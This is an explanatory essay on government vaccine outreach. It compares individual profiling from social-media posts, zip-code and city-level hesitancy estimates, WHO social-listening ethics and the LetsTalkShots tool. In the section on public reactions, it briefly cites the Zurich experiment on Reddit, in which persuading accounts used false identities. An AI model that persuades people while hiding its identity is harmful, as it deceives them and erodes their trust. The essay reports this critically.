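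Andrić and Kasirzadeh would allow targeting, but they would require the government to justify each campaign publicly, including why targeting is better than the alternatives, and to involve the people it hopes to reach. As an example, they describe a Police Scotland campaign whose designers first interviewed people who had escaped violence. Almost 500 of the people it targeted asked for help within three months, but there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the interviews contributed. Andrić and Kasirzadeh also propose an independent body to oversee such campaigns, since governments may not regulate themselves.

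Susser recommends that agencies store their messages and log who has seen them, so that auditors can review both. In vaccine outreach, this log would amount to another list of people the department considered undecided. Auditors could avoid most of the privacy risk by examining the messages and selection rules first, and looking at individual records only if they suspect unfair treatment.

There is also a case for governments to act. Collier and colleagues point out that scammers and extremists already use these tools, and they take seriously the argument that the state has some duty to counter them or help communities do so. This is a good reason for a health department to answer false claims on the platforms where they spread, but a weaker reason to profile the people who read them.

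### How people react when they find out

The strongest practical argument against hidden persuasion is that people may stop trusting health authorities if they discover it, though people often claim this more confidently than the evidence supports. Collier, Flynn and their co-authors call hostile reactions to such campaigns "blowback", and argue from earlier research that secrecy can damage an institution's legitimacy and stigmatise the targeted groups. Their examples include SuperSisters, a website for Muslim teenagers that caused controversy when it emerged that the Home Office had secretly funded it. But they did not measure trust before and after any campaign. Brown also expects people to lose trust if they uncover sneaky persuasion, but acknowledges that this is rather speculative.

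Samaritans Radar and the Zurich experiment on Reddit made some people very angry about undisclosed monitoring and persuasion. A typical recipient of a health message might react differently, because people who complain are not a random sample and the Reddit accounts also used false identities.

In marketing experiments, people responded less favourably to an advertisement when they learned that it used something a company had inferred about them than when it used something they had stated. This suggests that the woman would mind the loyalty appeal more than the safety answer. But those advertisements sold products. People might be more forgiving of a health department because it has nothing to sell, or less forgiving because they expect better of it.

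The people vaccine outreach most wants to reach may already distrust the government, and learning that a health department had profiled them could confirm their suspicions. A department that tests tailored messages should therefore measure trust as well as intent to vaccinate, and tell recipients during the test how it chose them. Otherwise it would learn only how people react before they know they were profiled.

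### "You see this because..."

Before sending a message, a department can test it by writing an honest explanation of why the recipient is getting it, then asking whether the message would still persuade someone who had read that explanation.

| Message | Honest explanation | Would it still persuade? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety answer | "You asked on X how researchers tested the vaccine so fast." | Probably, because the evidence is as good as before |
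| Facts about protecting others | "Your posts suggest that you care about protecting your neighbours." | Perhaps, if the inference does not offend her |
| Loyalty appeal | "Software read your posts and predicted that an appeal to loyalty would persuade you." | Much less likely, because she can now see the technique |

The test is useful because it identifies messages that depend on concealment, but a balanced and helpful message might fail it only because the woman dislikes being profiled. A misleading leaflet might also pass, since an honest explanation of why she received it would not reveal that it left out a side effect. The department would have to check separately whether the leaflet was balanced.

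Disclosure works as a remedy only if it is specific. The notice "You see this because you are over 18 and live in Leeds" could be true of the loyalty appeal and still hide the inference behind it. Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are targets does not neutralise manipulation. People would need to know who is trying to influence them, by what methods and why. A notice short enough not to overwhelm the reader leaves some of this out. Even a complete explanation may not stop an appeal from working, just as people sometimes hurry because of a shop's "sale ends tonight" banner even when they know it is a sales technique.

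Disclosure has other benefits. Someone who reads that the department considers her undecided can tell it that she was vaccinated months ago, or ask it to stop. If the department had to print such explanations, it might think harder about which inferences it was willing to defend.

However, platform rules could prevent the label from being this honest. On X, the label "You see this because your posts suggest that you are pregnant and unsure about the vaccine" would probably break the advertising rules on sensitive information, and a vaguer label would hide what the reader most needs to know.

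## Designs that infer less

A health department that inferred less about recipients would have less to explain to them. Some researchers would estimate hesitancy only for areas or groups, to decide where to campaign and which worries to answer in public. Others would ask people about their concerns and respond to what they say. Neither design needs a stored guess about what a particular person thinks.

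### Estimating hesitancy by zip code

*Predicting zip code-level vaccine hesitancy in US Metropolitan Areas using machine learning* (Melotte and Kejriwal, 2022), published a month before Weinzierl and Harabagiu's profiling system, describes a system that used tweets to estimate hesitancy in American zip codes. Melotte and Kejriwal chose not to make predictions about individuals, partly to protect privacy. They also saw no accurate way to check such a prediction without polling the person. Researchers can check a zip code estimate against an independent survey of residents.

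The two researchers used tweets about COVID-19 with precise coordinates, posted in nine large metropolitan areas between March and December 2020. After removing zip codes with fewer than ten tweets or incomplete data, they had 29,458 tweets from 493 zip codes. They measured true hesitancy as the share of respondents in each zip code who said in a July and August 2020 Gallup survey that they would refuse a free, approved COVID-19 vaccine. This share averaged 24%.

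The system worked in four steps:

1. The researchers labelled every tweet with the hesitancy score of its zip code, whatever the tweet said.
2. Software converted the text of each tweet into 300 numbers that roughly represent its meaning.
3. A regression model learned to predict the score from these numbers, using 80% of the tweets.
4. The model predicted a score for each remaining tweet, and the average for a zip code became its estimate.

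Many of the tweets had nothing to do with vaccines. One tweet about a family's quarantine on a San Diego beach had a hesitancy score of 100% because everyone Gallup had polled in that zip code had said no to vaccination. The method relies on small differences in how people write in more and less hesitant places, which might show up in an average even though a single tweet reveals almost nothing.

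The differences were very faint. The best version of the system had a typical error (root mean square error) of 0.308, or about 31 percentage points. Assigning every zip code the average hesitancy would have given an error of 0.334, so the tweets reduced the error by only 8%. In 179 zip codes (36%), the estimate was wrong by at least 20 points. *Understanding the determinants of vaccine hesitancy in the United States* (Sasse, Mahabir and colleagues, 2024) describes the accuracy as very low.

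Small samples in the survey may be part of the problem, since no system could predict the chance variation they produce. Some zip codes had a hesitancy rate of exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that Gallup polled very few people there. Even if the true rate had been 24% everywhere, polling two people per zip code would have given a standard deviation of 0.30, close to the 0.33 in the data.

In another respect, the test was too easy, because every zip code appeared in both the training and the test data. The model had already learned from the survey answers it then had to predict. An authority would want estimates for places nobody had surveyed, and the study does not show how accurate the estimates would be there.

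Melotte and Kejriwal recommend their method as an early warning to supplement surveys, and advise against using it for highly sensitive predictions. Its main attraction is its low cost. To estimate hesitancy to within 10 percentage points in each of the 493 zip codes, a survey would need about 70 respondents per zip code, or 34,500 in total. Sasse and colleagues put the price of a cheaper telephone survey at $22 a person, which would bring the total to about $760,000. Existing survey data can cost much less but may be months old.

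### Tweets and survey answers in 14 metropolitan areas

Larger areas have enough survey respondents for a fairer comparison. *Using COVID-19 Vaccine Attitudes Found in Tweets to Predict Vaccine Perceptions* (Sigalo and Frias-Martinez, 2023) compared 92,453 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with 240,242 answers to a US Census Bureau survey. Both came from the same 14 metropolitan areas between January and May 2021. The researchers measured sentiment and emotions such as fear and trust with software that looks up each word of a tweet in a list. Its results matched a human reader's on 73% of a sample of 1,000 tweets.

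They then tested whether the tweets predicted the share of survey respondents who would probably or definitely refuse a vaccine. A model that estimated a separate baseline for each metropolitan area explained 93% of the variation. When the researchers treated the differences between areas as random, the figure fell to 9.4%. This suggests that most of the first model's success came from the area baselines. For willingness to get vaccinated, the same change lowered the figure only from 94% to 82.5%.

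The direction of the results is a bigger problem for campaign planners. A higher share of negative tweets was associated with *less* hesitancy in the survey, and a higher share of tweets expressing trust was associated with less willingness to get vaccinated. An official who treated a high share of negative tweets as a sign of hesitancy could have sent help to the wrong city.

Sigalo and Frias-Martinez suggest several explanations. The software may have misclassified sarcastic tweets, and people whose employers require vaccination may get the vaccine and complain about it online. Twitter's users were also younger, better educated and more liberal than the public. A current language model would interpret the tweets better, but the people who wrote them would still be unrepresentative. The researchers' conclusion that tweets can provide much of the information in a survey is too strong for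 vaccine hesitancy.

### What an average hides

Even an accurate average for an area is weak evidence about any one resident. If hesitancy in a zip code were 48%, twice the average in the Gallup data, most residents would still be willing to get vaccinated, and a leaflet that addressed everyone as a doubter would be wrong about them. An authority that treats everyone in a hesitant area as hesitant commits the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of its members.

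A map of hesitant areas can also stigmatise the people who live there. Ho and Caals (2025), in *The WHO Pandemic Agreement’s Missing Epistemic Architectures*, cite an analysis of press coverage in Sydney and Melbourne, where lockdowns were stricter in poorer areas with many migrants than in richer ones. Newspapers had portrayed poorer residents as more exposed to the virus, which may have contributed to the stricter lockdowns. A published list of hesitant zip codes could lead to similar treatment of their residents, including those already vaccinated.

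Grouping people does not always hide them. Melotte and Kejriwal kept zip codes with as few as ten tweets, and one or two people could have written all ten. An authority that wanted the privacy benefits of group-level analysis would have to combine small areas or leave them out.

Defenders of this design can reply that a health department can help people without knowing who is hesitant. If tweets in one city increasingly mention blood clots, the department can publish the evidence on clots for everyone. It can also open an evening clinic in a district with low uptake without telling residents that they are seen as doubting vaccines. X's rules allow this kind of aggregate analysis as long as the department stores no usernames.

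### WHO's guidance on social listening

WHO's own approach focuses on groups. According to *Managing an infodemic in the global south*, social listening reports set out a community's concerns and questions and recommend how to respond. In its *mpox taxonomy for social listening*, WHO tells analysts to look for themes, narratives and information gaps, and to pay attention to stigma and vulnerable groups. Analysts can do all of this without recording who wrote a post.

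In April 2025 WHO launched guidance for governments, organisations and individuals on the ethics of social listening in public health emergencies. The launch announcement, reproduced in HIFA's *WHO EPI-WIN* (2025), lists the main risks as privacy breaches, misuse of data, harm to vulnerable populations and loss of trust in health institutions. The guidance relates social listening to human rights, sets out ethical principles and proposes ways to apply them.

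WHO staff and ethicists in Zurich explained the thinking behind it in a commentary. According to University of Zurich's *New publication in BMJ Public Health*, they highlight five principles in line with the guidance:

- Authorities should be open about what data they collect and how they use it.
- Affected communities should take part in decisions.
- Authorities should recognise that some groups are more vulnerable than others.
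- Humans should oversee any analysis by AI.
- Authorities should invest in education and information literacy for the long term.

The commentary argues that such safeguards make social listening more effective, because people who see it as surveillance may stop trusting and following health advice.

The guidance also includes a principle of epistemic justice, which Ho and Caals explain as fairness to people as sources of knowledge. They give the example of contact tracers in New South Wales, Australia, who used interviews and surveillance data to work out how people had caught COVID-19. When the two conflicted, officials sometimes disbelieved people from marginalised groups because of prejudice. An authority would commit a similar wrong if a woman said she trusted the vaccine and officials believed her "Undecided" label instead.

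According to *Social Listening and its Issues* (Doan, 2025), a 2021 WHO conference report acknowledged that social listening could be abused to identify citizens with "deviant" opinions, and that predictive modelling could be a first step towards censorship. Under WHO's general guidelines on public-health surveillance, as summarised by The Communication Initiative, agencies should not share personally identifiable data with bodies likely to use them against individuals, or for purposes unrelated to public health.

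That rule would stop a health department from giving a list of "Conspirators" to the police but not from compiling one, since it assumes that health agencies will sometimes hold identifiable data. Under the same guidelines, governments are obliged to publish surveillance results and act on the problems they reveal. A department that found hesitancy concentrated in one poor neighbourhood would therefore have to publish its findings without stigmatising the residents.

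Doan criticises WHO for never settling on one definition of social listening. Some documents define it as monitoring public discussion, while others include influencing people. One describes hesitant people in the "movable middle" as those "who can likely be nudged". Doan compares this with Vietnam, where the government has described software that collects posts from social networks, classifies the opinions and emotions in them, and can help "manage" public opinion. A health authority may have much better intentions, but its software would collect similar material. The operators' rules determine whether the software reports on a city or on a named resident, and a later government could change those rules.

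### LetsTalkShots

Outreach programs can avoid this problem by asking people about their concerns instead of collecting their posts. *LetsTalkShots* (Salmon, Dudley and colleagues, 2023) describes a website that matches short animations to a visitor's concerns about vaccines. The visitor answers a few questions about age group, ethnicity, zip code, perceived risk of disease, intentions and worries. The site then selects three to eight minutes of video.

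A visitor without concerns sees a doctor or other trusted speaker, an animation about the benefits of vaccination, and a firm recommendation. A visitor worried about vaccine ingredients, for example, sees an animation about ingredients before the one about benefits, and the speaker ends by stressing that the choice is the visitor's. The site asks about specific worries only if a visitor does not feel confident about getting vaccinated. This reduces the risk of introducing people to myths they had never heard, a risk that a hesitancy questionnaire also carries.

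To build the site, the team identified 74 topics from earlier research, and scientists and a scriptwriter turned them into animations. The team then held 67 discussion groups with 325 people, including parents, pregnant women, adolescents and older adults. All had at least one concern that the animations addressed. Their advice often conflicted, with some wanting more information and others a shorter video.

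But participants repeatedly said that they disliked being told to get vaccinated, distrusted words such as "safest", and felt that reminders of how refusal affects other people were meant to shame them. The team softened the wording for visitors with concerns and put more emphasis on choice. Software that read these people's posts might have identified their worries, but it could not have determined how they would react to an answer. Any department that plans to appeal to residents' loyalty risks the same complaint about shaming.

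In September 2022 the team tested the animations on 2,272 English-speaking American adults from a nationally representative panel. Respondents with concerns watched an animation about one of those concerns, then the one about benefits. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each description.

| Respondents | Interesting | Clear | Helpful | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86% | 96% | 87% | 82% |
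| Had received a COVID-19 vaccine | 89% | 98% | 92% | 90% |
| Had not received a COVID-19 vaccine | 62% | 89% | 60% | 36% |
| Not confident in vaccine safety | 67% | 87% | 67% | 46% |

Salmon and colleagues consider 46% a good result, because it is hard to win the trust of people who doubt that vaccines are safe. Still, almost two-thirds of the people unvaccinated against COVID-19 did not find the animations trustworthy, although nearly all found them clear.

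The survey collected only these ratings and did not measure whether the animations changed anyone's intentions or led to vaccinations. It had no comparison group. It also did not show anyone an animation about a worry they did not have, so it cannot establish whether the matching made any difference.

Better evidence comes from a randomised trial of an earlier version, MomsTalkShots, with 2,092 pregnant women in Georgia and Colorado. Among women who were unsure about the flu vaccine or did not intend to get it, those with access to the site were 61% more likely to be vaccinated, according to their medical records. The difference was 13 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 21% to 34%. This is a large effect in the group that outreach is meant to help. However, the comparison was with women who did not use the site, so good general information might have worked as well. In the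 HPV trials, chatbots that were given parents' concerns or could ask about them did no better than official materials.

### Who comes when asked

The main weakness of asking first is that people have to visit the site. Salmon and colleagues acknowledge that building it does not ensure that anyone will use it. They are working with clinics that send patients the link before an appointment, and are exploring ways to direct people to the site from social media. People who have no regular doctor, or who delete messages about vaccines without reading them, would miss the link.

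In the invented example of 100,000 users, a general leaflet that reached all 10,000 undecided people produced 500 extra vaccinations. If LetsTalkShots raised uptake by 13 points, as its predecessor did, about 3,850 of the undecided (38%) would have to use it to match the leaflet. This assumes that the effect would be as large outside an obstetrician's office.

Asking patients about their attitudes does not remove every privacy concern. When a patient uses LetsTalkShots through a clinic, the doctor receives a profile of the patient's intentions and concerns, with suggested responses. The patient supplied this information, so it is much less likely to be wrong than a label based on two tweets. But a patient who answers frankly on a website may not want a doctor to read the answers, so the clinic should say who will see them before asking.

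The site is also expensive to produce and maintain. It contains about ten hours of video, with some 60 local speakers and 60 personal stories for 16 communities. When the Novavax COVID-19 vaccine became available, the team needed two weeks to revise several animations. The team then had to change the ingredients animation for every age group because of a new study of aluminium in vaccines and asthma.

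### Comparing the designs

| | Group-level listening | Asking first | Individual profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Can inform help for a whole area, but misses the worries of people who do not post | People who open the tool and answer | Users who post about vaccines |
| Accuracy | Weak for zip codes, mixed for cities | Good if people answer honestly | Poor at finding the undecided |
| Privacy | Requires collecting posts, but not storing names | People choose what to reveal | Requires a stored label for each person |
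| Cost | Low, apart from access to posts | High to build, low for each extra user | Low for each profile, plus the cost of checking |
| Speed | Almost immediate | Immediate for users, but slow to update | Fast, until a questionnaire has to follow |

Individual profiling has one clear advantage over both alternatives. It could, in principle, find someone who has doubts, lives in an area where most people are vaccinated and would never open a vaccine website. Group-level listening would miss this person, and so would a tool that asks first, because they would never visit the site. The advantage depends on the software recognising such people from their posts, and on their paying attention when the department writes to them.

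The two alternatives can also make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Suppose that posts in a city show growing worry about vaccines and fertility. The health department could advertise a page headed "Questions about vaccines and fertility?" to every adult in the city and let those who open it say what concerns them. It would know which question to answer without identifying who had asked it on X, and only people who had answered a question would receive a tailored message. The department would still miss people who ignore the advertisement, but it could reach some of them with the reminders and extra appointments it offers to everyone.
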